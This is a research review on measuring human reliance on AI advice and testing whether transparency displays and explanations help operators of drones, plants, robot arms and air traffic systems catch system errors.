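Researchers can also ask the operator to predict what the system will do in a new situation. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues of whether people can learn to do this. If drone software labels 95% of images correctly, a person can predict most of its labels just by naming what is in each image. Only the images it gets wrong show whether the person has learned its weaknesses. It is useful for an operator to know that the software might label a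 sun-warmed water tank "person", but this is easier to predict at a desk than to remember with four drones in the air.

### Signals from the body

Eye trackers, heart monitors and brain sensors collect data continuously without questioning the operator. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a supplement to other measures and advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a main measure of trust. Both also change with stress and effort. Eye tracking can show that the operator looked at the thermal image, but not that they recognised the tank.

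Brain recordings may measure trust closer to the moment of decision. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, had 38 students work in pairs with an AI agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. Sensors on the head used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain. The researchers found it feasible to predict whether a student would trust the agent from the 15 seconds of recording before a decision. Like a questionnaire, even a perfect version of this method would not show whether people detect errors, because trusting the agent is a mistake only when the agent is wrong.

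### Counting the errors that operators catch

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish two kinds of thing from how readily they choose one answer. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. For overrides, the "signal" is a wrong output. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs rejected.

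The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the operator. Right outputs vary in how suspicious they look, following a bell curve, and wrong outputs follow a second curve of the same width, centred higher. The operator rejects everything above some level of suspicion. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

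d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. An operator who cannot tell right from wrong outputs has a d' of 0. With these definitions, a positive c means the operator tends to accept outputs, and a negative c means the operator tends to reject them. Some papers, such as *Beyond AI advice* (2026), use the opposite sign for c.

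Suppose an operator reviews 200 drone proposals, 20 of which are wrong, without explanations. The operator then reviews a matched set of 200 with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 180) | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 181 | 184 |
| H | 0.50 | 0.30 |
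| F | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| d' | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Without explanations, z(H) is 0 and z(F) is −1.64, which gives a d' of 1.64 and a c of 0.82. With explanations, z(H) is −0.52 and z(F) is −2.29, so d' is about 1.8 and c about 1.4.

With explanations, the operator agrees with the system 96% of the time instead of 90.5%, but has barely improved at telling wrong proposals from right ones. The operator has mostly become readier to accept proposals, which avoids seven needless rejections but raises missed errors from 10 to 14. This still produces three more correct decisions overall, because 90% of the proposals are right.

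Here the explanations do more good than harm only if a missed error is less than 1.75 times as harmful as a needless rejection, because they prevent seven needless rejections for every four missed errors they add. If a needless rejection wastes two minutes and a missed error sends a drone into a power line, the operator was better off without the explanations.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the standard result that the best cut-off depends on the payoffs and on how common errors are. In this example, the best cut-off is c = ln(9 × R) / d', where 9 is the ratio of right to wrong outputs and R is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If the two mistakes cost the same and d' is 1.7, the best c is about 1.3, close to the operator's bias with explanations. If a miss costs nine times as much, the best c is 0, and an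 operator with that bias would reject about 16 of the 20 wrong proposals and 36 of the 180 right ones. If misses are that costly, the operator in the table accepts too readily in both conditions.

This pattern also appears in experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved overall reliance without making people measurably better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Yet studies still usually measure accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that each had an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 13 reported overreliance.

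Signal detection estimates are imprecise when errors are few. In the example, the standard error of d' is about 0.3 without explanations and 0.4 with them, so a change from 1.6 to 1.8 could easily be chance. If the two bell curves differ in width, a change in bias alone can also shift d'. And an operator who rejects no right outputs has an F of 0, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common remedy, which adds 0.5 to the count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. With this correction, a perfect operator judging 6 wrong outputs and 14 right ones would score a d' of 3.3, and missing one error would cut it to 2.6. Researchers should therefore report the raw counts beside d' and c.

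### Decisions before and after advice

A different approach compares what people decide before and after they see the system's advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios, which *Knowing About Knowing* calls relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = times the person switched to correct advice / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct

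RSR = times the person kept a correct answer / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose an operator mislabels ten thermal images, then sees the software's correct labels and switches to them on six. The operator's relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 0.6. On five other images, the operator is right at first and the software is wrong. The operator keeps the right answer on two of them, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 0.4. Someone who always follows the software scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The ideal is 1 on both.

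The ratios count only the cases where advice could change the outcome. If an operator already believed that a shape was a person and the software agreed, an agreement fraction would count that as reliance, though the software may have had no influence. Schemmer and colleagues leave out all such cases, but this also leaves out those where the operator and the software make the same mistake. If both take the water tank for a survivor, the drone circles the tank and neither ratio changes. These shared errors may matter most for safety, because neither the operator nor the software will correct the other.

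Both ratios also require a first judgement, which many operators never make. A drone operator usually sees the image and the label "person" together, so there is no earlier answer to keep or abandon and neither ratio can be calculated. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also bases its measure on the assumption that researchers know what the person predicted before receiving the advice. The user of a brain-controlled arm fits this scheme even less well, because they have no first opinion about what the decoder will produce.

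Researchers can create a first judgement by hiding the advice until the person has answered, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. This changes the job, because the operator must study the image before seeing the software's advice, a step that busy operators skip. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" (designs that make people stop and think) among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. A two-step test may therefore make operators look better at catching errors than they would be in flight. If the real job has one step, H and F are better measures because they require only a final decision and a known right answer. A separate group could judge the same images without advice to show how hard each one is.

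### What a sound test needs

To isolate the effect of explanations, a study should give its control group the same system without them. If the control group has no system at all, the comparison mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of explaining it. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) divided 57 people evenly into three groups to check alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The control group saw only the software's verdict. The second group also saw explanations on a dashboard, and the third got them through a chatbot that drew on the same evidence.

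Every participant judged the same 20 alerts, which the researchers had chosen so that 14 were right and 6 were wrong. Some wrong alerts had high stated confidence and some right ones had low confidence, so the software's confidence didn't predict whether it was correct. This kept participants from finding the errors simply by rejecting low-confidence alerts. But it also means the study can't show how well people would use a confidence figure that does predict correctness, as a good system's should.

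**Planted errors** should be of known kinds. In a test based on a flood search, researchers might include a tank labelled as a person, a battery forecast based on old wind data, and a detour to a building that crews have already cleared. Operators need some way to catch each error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. A test with only random errors would make every display look useless. Researchers should report detection for each kind of error, because an explanation that helps operators notice mislabelled tanks may not help them notice old wind data. Some cases should also pair a correct output with a faulty explanation, or a faulty output with a correct explanation. Raees and Papangelis credit this distinction to Morrison and colleagues.

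Tests should use realistic error rates, but this conflicts with the need for enough errors to measure detection. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a model that was right 86% of the time. They selected the 16 reviews so that the model's advice was right only half the time, which gave each person eight errors in a short session. But on a two-way choice, advice that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss, and a participant who noticed would have been right to ignore it. At a more realistic error rate of 1%, an operator would have to review 2,000 outputs to see 20 errors, which would take almost 17 hours at 30 seconds per output.

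Detection rates estimated from only a few errors are very uncertain. If an operator catches 3 of 6 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 19% to 81%. For 10 of 20 it runs from 30% to 70%, and for 50 of 100 from 40% to 60%. Recruiting more people makes the group average more precise but adds little information about any one operator. An average of 50% could include some operators who catch nearly everything and others who catch almost nothing. A reasonable compromise is to spread the test over several days, with an error rate somewhat above the real one, and to test a second group at a lower rate to see whether detection falls.

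**Time pressure** should affect the scoring as well as the scenario. Each proposal needs a deadline, and a rejection that comes after the drone has hit the wire should count as a miss. The operator should also be doing the rest of the job, including handling the other three drones. If the real interface has a "hold" button, researchers should report its use separately, because counting every hold as "accept" or "reject" would distort both H and F.

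If there are enough trained operators, each should try every version of the interface. The researchers then need two matched sets of errors. Half the operators see set A with explanations and set B without, and the other half see the reverse. If the same errors were used twice, an operator who had been fooled by one, such as an error about a tank, would recognise it the second time, and the researchers might wrongly attribute the improvement to the explanations.

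### Students, proxy tasks and single sessions

Few studies come close to this design. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Such studies are inexpensive and can be large, with about 309 participants on average. They are useful for comparing early designs, but applying their results to operators is problematic.

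Students lack the outside knowledge needed to detect many errors. A search operator may know about the heater on the roof, but students have only the display, so a convincing explanation may be the best evidence they have. Studies of students could therefore overstate or understate how much explanations help professionals. Explanations may help students more by teaching them basic facts about the task, or less because students can't tell a good reason from a bad one. Testing more students would not show which is true.

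Proxy tasks differ from the real job in stakes and workload. Judging hotel reviews, like supervising drones, involves making a decision with advice, but each review stays on the screen and a mistake costs the participant a 12-cent bonus. Raees and Papangelis note that people put more effort into checking AI when the benefit of a correct answer clearly outweighs the work, so participants with little at stake may accept advice more carelessly than operators in a real search. But participants with nothing else to do can examine every case, which a real operator cannot. Nguyen and colleagues did use drone alerts, but they showed them to people who were auditing past incidents. These participants all had experience with AI or machine learning, but they did not have to be drone operators.

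Single-session experiments don't show how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a system. Kohn and colleagues explain that trust at first depends largely on a person's general disposition, but soon depends more on their experience with the particular machine. A participant who knows that the experiment is about AI errors, and sees six of them in 20 alerts, has more reason to watch for errors than an operator who rarely sees one. The operator may only glance at familiar explanations. To measure error detection under those conditions, researchers would have to insert simulated errors into routine work, with safeguards to stop any error the operator accepted before it reached the aircraft.

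## Does showing a system's state and reasoning improve operators' performance?

Operators who judge a system's proposals usually decide better when the display shows the reasons for each proposal. The benefit is less consistent when they supervise a system that acts on its own, and researchers have rarely measured performance in people who only watch. Several of the experiments recorded right and wrong decisions separately, which shows whether operators got better at judging the system's advice or just accepted more of it.

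### Judging proposals, supervising and watching

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched two decades of research for experiments that compared more and less transparent versions of a system in safety-critical work. Of 1,575 papers, 17 qualified, and the oldest dated from 2014. About half simulated military tasks, mostly with drones or ground troops. The reviewers grouped the studies by what the operator had to do:

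| Operator's job | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | More correct decisions in three studies, no change in one; response times mixed | Measured in one study, with conflicting results | No change |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged |
| Watch only | 6 | Rarely measured | Mostly unchanged | Mixed |

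The third group provides little evidence about performance because its participants had almost nothing to do. Someone who rides in a simulated self-driving car and never touches the controls makes no decisions that researchers can score.

Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload, which is reassuring because a common objection to transparency is that reading takes effort. In one, people supervised a robot on a track and had more text to read. In the other, an eye tracker showed that people's gaze rested longer on displays with more symbols, which may mean only that they were reading the symbols.

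Many papers reported too few statistics to combine, so the review counts studies instead of estimating the average size of the benefit. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 studies used students or other non-experts. Only five studies measured performance, situation awareness and workload together.

### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, plan A was wrong because of outside information that participants had to take into account themselves, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

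At the lowest level, the display showed only the plan. The middle level added reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level also showed which information was uncertain, by making the relevant wedges and vehicle icons see-through and including statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, gives the rates of correct acceptance and rejection. The table adds d' (sensitivity) and c (bias), two measures from signal detection theory calculated from those rates.

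| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | about 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | about 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Bias (c) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Sensitivity more than doubled while bias hardly changed, so participants became much better at telling wrong plans from right ones. The d' values are approximate because they use group averages and each person saw only three wrong recommendations per level. Neither response time nor workload rose with transparency. Participants trusted the program's recommendations more at the highest level than at the lowest, and in this case their judgement improved along with their trust.

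The task suited transparency because participants had received the messages they needed to spot a bad plan, and the reasons on the display were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Operators could therefore compare a true statement about the plan with a true message from headquarters. Mercado and colleagues did not test errors in which the stated reason is also wrong, as when drone software mistakes a water tank for a survivor.

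Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, put errors into the displayed information. They divided 193 people, mostly students, into four groups, and each person completed 120 missions. For each mission, a program called the Recommender compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover them, then adjusted the figures for hazards such as thunderstorms. Its information and advice were both correct on 65% of missions for two of the groups and on 90% for the other two.

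At each level of reliability, one group saw the Recommender's final scores and which vehicle it rated better on each measure. The other group also saw how it had calculated the scores. If a storm on the map added 14 minutes to a drone's journey but the Recommender had added only 10, the more detailed display showed 10 minutes. If the Recommender had left the storm out of its calculation, the storm's symbol was missing from the graph.

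The more detailed display improved several results:

| | Final scores | Scores and calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |

The acceptance measure is stricter than usual because participants also had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. With final scores alone, participants correctly accepted fewer recommendations when the Recommender was less reliable. Showing the calculation removed that difference, probably because participants could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of relying on the Recommender's record.

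Seeing the calculation did not significantly improve people's rejection of wrong plans. When the Recommender was 90% reliable, people who saw the calculation rejected 65% of its wrong plans, and people who did not see it rejected 67%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the more detailed display checked it less closely when the Recommender was usually right, but they did not track eye movements and so could not confirm this.

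The time saved could still matter to an operator with four drones, although the participants considered only one mission at a time. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the time saved to their icons and graphs, because earlier studies had mostly added text.

In a later study, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, transparency helped people use automated advice correctly, but telling them how confident the system was did not. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that extra information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. This suggests that the information helped people check a recommendation more than it helped them work out the answer themselves.

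In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much to see. The operators were no more accurate than with a fixed display, which gives little support to proposals to let operators adjust the amount of explanation themselves. Telling operators to be careful may not help either. In a study reported in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the system told people to slow down and check the display whenever their trust was inappropriate. The messages did not make their decisions more accurate, but a more transparent display did.

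### Supervising an automated power plant

Supervisors have to watch both the system and the process it controls. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested transparency for this kind of work in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Their participants were licensed control-room operators, which makes the study unusually relevant to professionals.

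In the first two experiments, operators ran the plant with automation that controlled individual components. The more transparent version showed the automation's activity beside each component on the plant display, and also used dedicated displays and spoken messages. With this version, operators responded faster to faults, detected more deviations and found the task less complex. In the second experiment, operators rated their own situation awareness higher when messages gave the cause of an equipment failure as well as reporting the failure.

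In the third experiment, a single program started up the whole plant from cold while the operators monitored it and intervened if it stopped. Extra displays showed the current step, alerts, and past and planned actions. The displays made no difference to situation awareness, workload or whether the operators achieved their goals. But with the displays, operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of its information.

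Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew operators' attention away from the plant, and that watching both may have been too much. This is plausible but hard to establish from the results, because the third experiment changed the type of automation as well as the display. The operators might have struggled to supervise a plant-wide program even if the main screen had shown its activity.

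### Showing a robot arm's guess about the goal

The user of a shared-autonomy arm already knows the goal and needs to find out whether the software has guessed it. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested how best to show that guess. Their arm combined the user's joystick command with its own movement towards the object it thought the user wanted:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

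Here u_h is the user's command, u_r is the software's, and α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the software's confidence. At α = 0.7, the software's command has a weight of 70%. If the software has high confidence in the wrong bottle, the user has to counteract its command, perhaps without knowing why the arm isn't moving as they intended.

The researchers kept this controller the same and changed only the feedback it gave. In one condition, the user got no feedback. A sparse visual display drew a box around the most likely object on a tablet screen, and a rich one drew boxes around all the candidates, with their names and probabilities. The sparse audio version named the most likely object when the guess changed. The rich audio version gave the probability of every candidate above 40%, as in "60 percent confident you want to grasp the bottle". Participants also controlled the arm without assistance.

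Twenty-five people recruited from a university campus each tried every condition in two tasks. In the shelving task, they put bottles and condiments on the correct shelves. In the sorting task, they had to put three of the six objects cluttering a table into recycling bins in a set order.

All four types of feedback increased the share of time that the inferred goal matched the assigned one, and reduced the number of times the inferred goal changed, which the researchers used as a measure of corrective input. The software inferred goals in the same way throughout, so people must have been steering differently. For example, a user who wanted the sports drink but saw a box around the mustard could steer more decisively towards the drink.

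The four types did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Showing the full set of probabilities therefore did not clearly improve coordination more than showing the name or outline of one object, although a study of 25 people could miss a small difference. Neither measure counts how often the arm picked up the wrong object, which is important to users.

Only the sparse visual display in the sorting task produced a statistically significant gain in trust over no feedback, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. In the shelving task, the same display raised average trust from 4.40 to 5.28, a gain almost as large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The study is therefore weak evidence that clutter changed the effect on trust.

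The study is better evidence that clutter changed what people liked. In the shelving task, 52% preferred the rich visual display and 24% the sparse one, while in the sorting task 16% preferred the rich display and 48% the sparse one. One participant had liked the confidence figures while shelving, but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Almost nobody chose the rich audio, which is harder to ignore than numbers on a screen because the spoken list continues while the arm moves.

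These results may not carry over fully to people who control an arm through brain signals. The researchers did not select participants for motor impairment, and a joystick lets users correct a wrong guess almost at once. Someone with a noisy decoder might recognise the mistake just as quickly but be unable to steer away from it.

### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

An air traffic controller often has several safe ways to separate two aircraft on converging paths. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2025), Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues tested a program that searches many possible trajectories and recommends one. Their participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors at a French aviation school, and 10 students who had almost finished their training.

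A plain display showed the recommended paths, the orders to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map showed the wider range of trajectories the program had explored, with green areas where the aircraft would stay more than seven nautical miles apart and red areas where they would come closer. The map let a controller see whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, and how long it could safely wait before turning.

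Workload, estimated from EEG recordings, was slightly lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), but the choice of display accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Participants were also more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048). An EEG index of acceptance, which compared activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.070), and neither did participants' ratings of how the tool would affect their work. None of the differences would be significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes.

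The interview responses were less favourable to the heat map. Students generally liked it, but the experts preferred the plain display and warned that coloured areas could clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought the heat map would be more useful for training and planning than for live control. The disagreement between experts and students fits poorly with the questionnaires, in which the heat map's effect on willingness did not differ significantly between the two groups. With so few people in each group, the questionnaires could easily have missed a real difference.

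Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could lead to fewer errors, but they collected questionnaires, interviews and EEG without recording whether controllers recognised a poor solution. Lower workload is compatible with their suggestion, because a green area may make it easier to see that a turn is safe, but it could also result from controllers looking at the colours and no longer estimating distances themselves.

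The plain display was also a strong baseline. Although the researchers call it a "black box", it showed the paths and the minimum distance, so controllers could already check whether the proposed solution kept the aircraft apart. The heat map mainly added information about solutions the program had not chosen, which would help a controller who wanted to change the plan more than one who only wanted to know whether it was safe.

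### Why the results vary

The studies disagree partly because they use "high transparency" to mean different things. In Mercado's experiment, it meant showing uncertainty. In Selkowitz and colleagues' study of a robot that accompanies soldiers, it meant showing predicted outcomes, and in Wright and colleagues' convoy simulation it meant showing the age of a report, as Bhaskara points out. If "high transparency" helped in one study and did nothing in another, we may learn little from that about transparency in general.

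Whether information helps operators probably depends more on its relevance to the decision than on its amount. Mercado's participants could use the program's reasons to find the assumption that a new message contradicted. The report age in the convoy study was ambiguous and did not help in this way. In another experiment by Wright and colleagues, people chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. Showing the reasoning behind the routes reduced fuel use, but people who also saw predictions of total resource use used more fuel than those who saw the reasoning alone. Those predictions were relevant to the decision, so relevance is not the whole explanation.

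**The layout** determines what operators have to give up to read the information. In the nuclear simulator, the component displays showed the automation's activity where operators were already looking, while the plant-wide displays required them to look elsewhere as well. The air traffic experts feared a similar problem on a single screen, since a heat map covers the area they need to watch.

**Task difficulty** can make explanations more or less useful. The controllers expected little help from AI in a simple conflict between two aircraft, but thought it might be useful when several were involved. A harder task leaves more to explain, but it also tends to fill the screen and take up the operator's attention. When the people sorting recycling had more objects to tell apart, they had less use for probabilities about all of them.

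A program's reliability affects which mistakes operators can make. An unreliable program leads people to reject good advice, and Gegoff's more detailed display largely prevented this. When a program is usually right, operators have fewer bad proposals to catch and less reason to read the evidence. The same display can therefore look very helpful in a study with many errors but make little difference to safety in routine work.

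People also differ in how well they can use the extra information. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), transparency improved accuracy only among participants with better control of their attention. Average accuracy could therefore improve even if some operators gain nothing from the display, and those operators may be the most likely to miss an error under pressure.

### How much to disclose

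The evidence for fuller disclosure comes from decisions in which the operator has to find a faulty assumption. In Mercado's experiment, operators rejected wrong plans more often when they saw the system's reasons, by 12 percentage points, and adding its uncertainty raised the rate by another 14. An operator who had seen only "plan A recommended" would have had much less to compare with the intelligence reports. People's preferences are a poor guide to how much information they need. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, Stowers and colleagues (2016) found that showing uncertainty in a similar interface improved performance but made the interface seem less usable, though Bhaskara notes that they did not report whether the differences were statistically significant.

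With Belsare's arm, naming one object improved coordination about as much as listing every probability, which supports keeping statements short. Further details also brought no reliable benefit in some of the military studies. Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing predicted outcomes improved people's understanding of their robot teammate, but adding uncertainty was not significantly better than the simpler displays. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty did not increase operators' trust any further. This is a weaker objection to showing uncertainty, because the information may be useful if it makes people more cautious.

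Differences in what the operators already knew explain much of this conflict. The person using the arm knows that they want the pasta box, so they can spot the mistake when the system outlines the plastic bottle. Seeing the probabilities of the other objects doesn't help them do this. Mercado's participants did not know the right plan in advance, but they knew a few facts that might make a plan wrong, so they needed to see which facts the program had used.

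A drone operator in a flood search may or may not need the drone's reason to judge a detour. Knowing that crews have cleared a building is enough to reject a detour there, but knowing about a heater on its roof helps only if the display gives the drone's reason. The best argument for showing at least the main reason along with the action is that the designer can't know which fact the operator will have.

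A display can give operators more information without giving them more to read. Gegoff's participants decided faster with the fuller display because it showed each adjustment on the bar it affected, so they did not have to reconstruct the calculation. A paragraph with the same numbers would probably have slowed them down. Advocates of short displays therefore have a stronger case against long messages than against detail.

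Existing experiments are poorly suited to finding the smallest display that works. All 17 studies in van de Merwe's review added information in layers, so participants who saw predictions had usually seen the reasons too. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested the SAT model's option of showing operators who are short of time the action and its outcome without the reasoning. Layered experiments can't test this option because their participants never see that combination.

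## Do explanations help people catch a system's mistakes?

Explanations sometimes help people catch a system's mistakes, but less reliably than designers had hoped. In many experiments, explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong outputs, and in some they led people to accept more wrong outputs. They helped most in tasks where using the explanation to check an answer was much quicker than working it out from scratch.

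Mercado's participants caught more wrong plans when they could compare accurate reasons with messages they had already received. Operators in real work often have neither accurate reasons nor earlier messages to compare them with.

### How an explanation can expose or hide a mistake

Suppose drone software has labelled a water tank as a person and proposes to circle the roof. An explanation can expose a false premise or reveal missing evidence. If the display shows "Warm shape, 60°C", the operator knows that the shape is too hot to be a survivor. If it shows "Thermal image only", the operator learns that the software has not used the ordinary camera, and can look at that camera's picture before agreeing.

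A different wording could do harm. "Heat pattern typical of a person lying down" gives the operator nothing to compare with what else they know, but it makes the label look carefully reasoned. An operator who would have opened the thermal image after reading only "person" may read this longer explanation and move on without looking at the image.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives two reasons why explanations rarely reveal mistakes clearly: a system can reach a wrong answer for a believable reason or a right answer for a bad one. For example, the drone software may be right that somebody is on the roof while its display highlights the chimney. An operator who rejects the detour because of the chimney abandons a survivor. To avoid that error, the operator has to search the image unaided, so the explanation saves no time.

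### A dashboard and a chatbot for drone alerts

In a study published in August 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared a dashboard, a chatbot and no explanation for people checking software that detects cyberattacks on drones. Six of the 20 alerts were wrong. The dashboard showed which features of the data had contributed to the software's verdict and what would have changed it, and let participants alter the values and see the result. The chatbot, which ran on the large language model Llama 3.1, presented the same evidence in prose. Everyone gave one judgement before using their interface and another afterwards.

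| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the software's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

When chatbot users were right at first and the software was wrong, they kept their answer only 11% of the time on average, compared with 29% for dashboard users and 57% for people who saw no explanation. Trust is unlikely to explain the difference between the two interfaces, because average trust was almost the same (4.23 for the chatbot and 4.20 for the dashboard).

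That difference may also be chance. With 19 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap of 0.18 in self-reliance has a standard error of about 0.12. The rise in relative AI reliance could easily be chance too, but the drop from 0.57 to 0.11 is too large to dismiss as chance. Nguyen and colleagues report tests across all three groups but none between pairs of groups. Several of their test statistics are much larger than 57 people with such varied scores would normally produce, which suggests that the tests counted each decision as if a different person had made it.

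Chatbot users were right 71% of the time, barely better than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every alert. If each answer simply accepted or rejected the software's verdict, the averages also imply how many right and wrong alerts people rejected. Without explanations, people rejected about 1.8 of the six wrong alerts and 3.4 of the 14 right ones. Dashboard users rejected about 1.8 wrong alerts and one right one, and chatbot users rejected 1.2 wrong alerts and one right one. Under that assumption, the explanations led people to reject fewer right alerts but did not help them catch wrong ones.

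Participants rated the chatbot's explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard's (4.10 versus 3.90) and said that asking questions in ordinary language made it easier to filter the information. Nguyen and colleagues tentatively offer the plausible interpretation that a coherent account may make uncertainty less noticeable than raw data does.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found a closer link between people's opinions and their mistakes. People who used explanations felt they understood the system better, found the explanations useful and trusted the system more, which partly accounted for their greater overreliance. People who correctly understood which features mattered tended to be more accurate and to switch to correct advice more often, but they also tended to give up correct judgements more often.

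### Trust in a record and trust in reasons

An operator may trust a drone swarm because it has usually been right or because its reasons make sense. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, had 32 people carry out tasks with a swarm at different levels of reliability and transparency. Both kinds of trust were associated with high reliance and faster responses. But trust based on transparency was associated with more correct rejections when the swarm was wrong, while trust based on reliability was associated with fewer.

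Eloy and colleagues summarise this study in causal terms, writing that reliability-based trust raised reliance compared with transparency-based trust, and that transparency-based trust increased correct rejections. But Hussein and colleagues reported correlations, which do not establish the cause. For example, people who examined the swarm's reasons closely may have both trusted those reasons more and caught more mistakes.

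The effect of reliability is clearer in a companion study, *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, because the researchers controlled reliability. Its 32 participants supervised drones that searched for targets and recommended whether to collect each one. When the recommendations were more reliable, people accepted more of the correct ones but rejected fewer of the wrong ones. This looks more like a greater tendency to accept recommendations (a change in bias, in signal detection terms) than a better ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones (sensitivity).

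Hussein and colleagues conclude that a swarm with a human in the decision loop needs transparency, especially when the swarm is highly reliable. This makes sense because people are tempted to stop checking a system with a good record. But a transparent display can help only if people still look at it, and in Gegoff's experiment the fuller display did not help people catch the more reliable program's mistakes.

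### Explanations that persuade

Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the systems they tested were far more accurate than the people using them. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People with help could have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers, so their improvement did not show that they had learned to judge its advice.

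Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed that advantage by choosing questions on which the AI and an average person were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to the logic questions.

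In the beer review task, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than either the AI or people working alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone. In the beer and logic tasks, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out.

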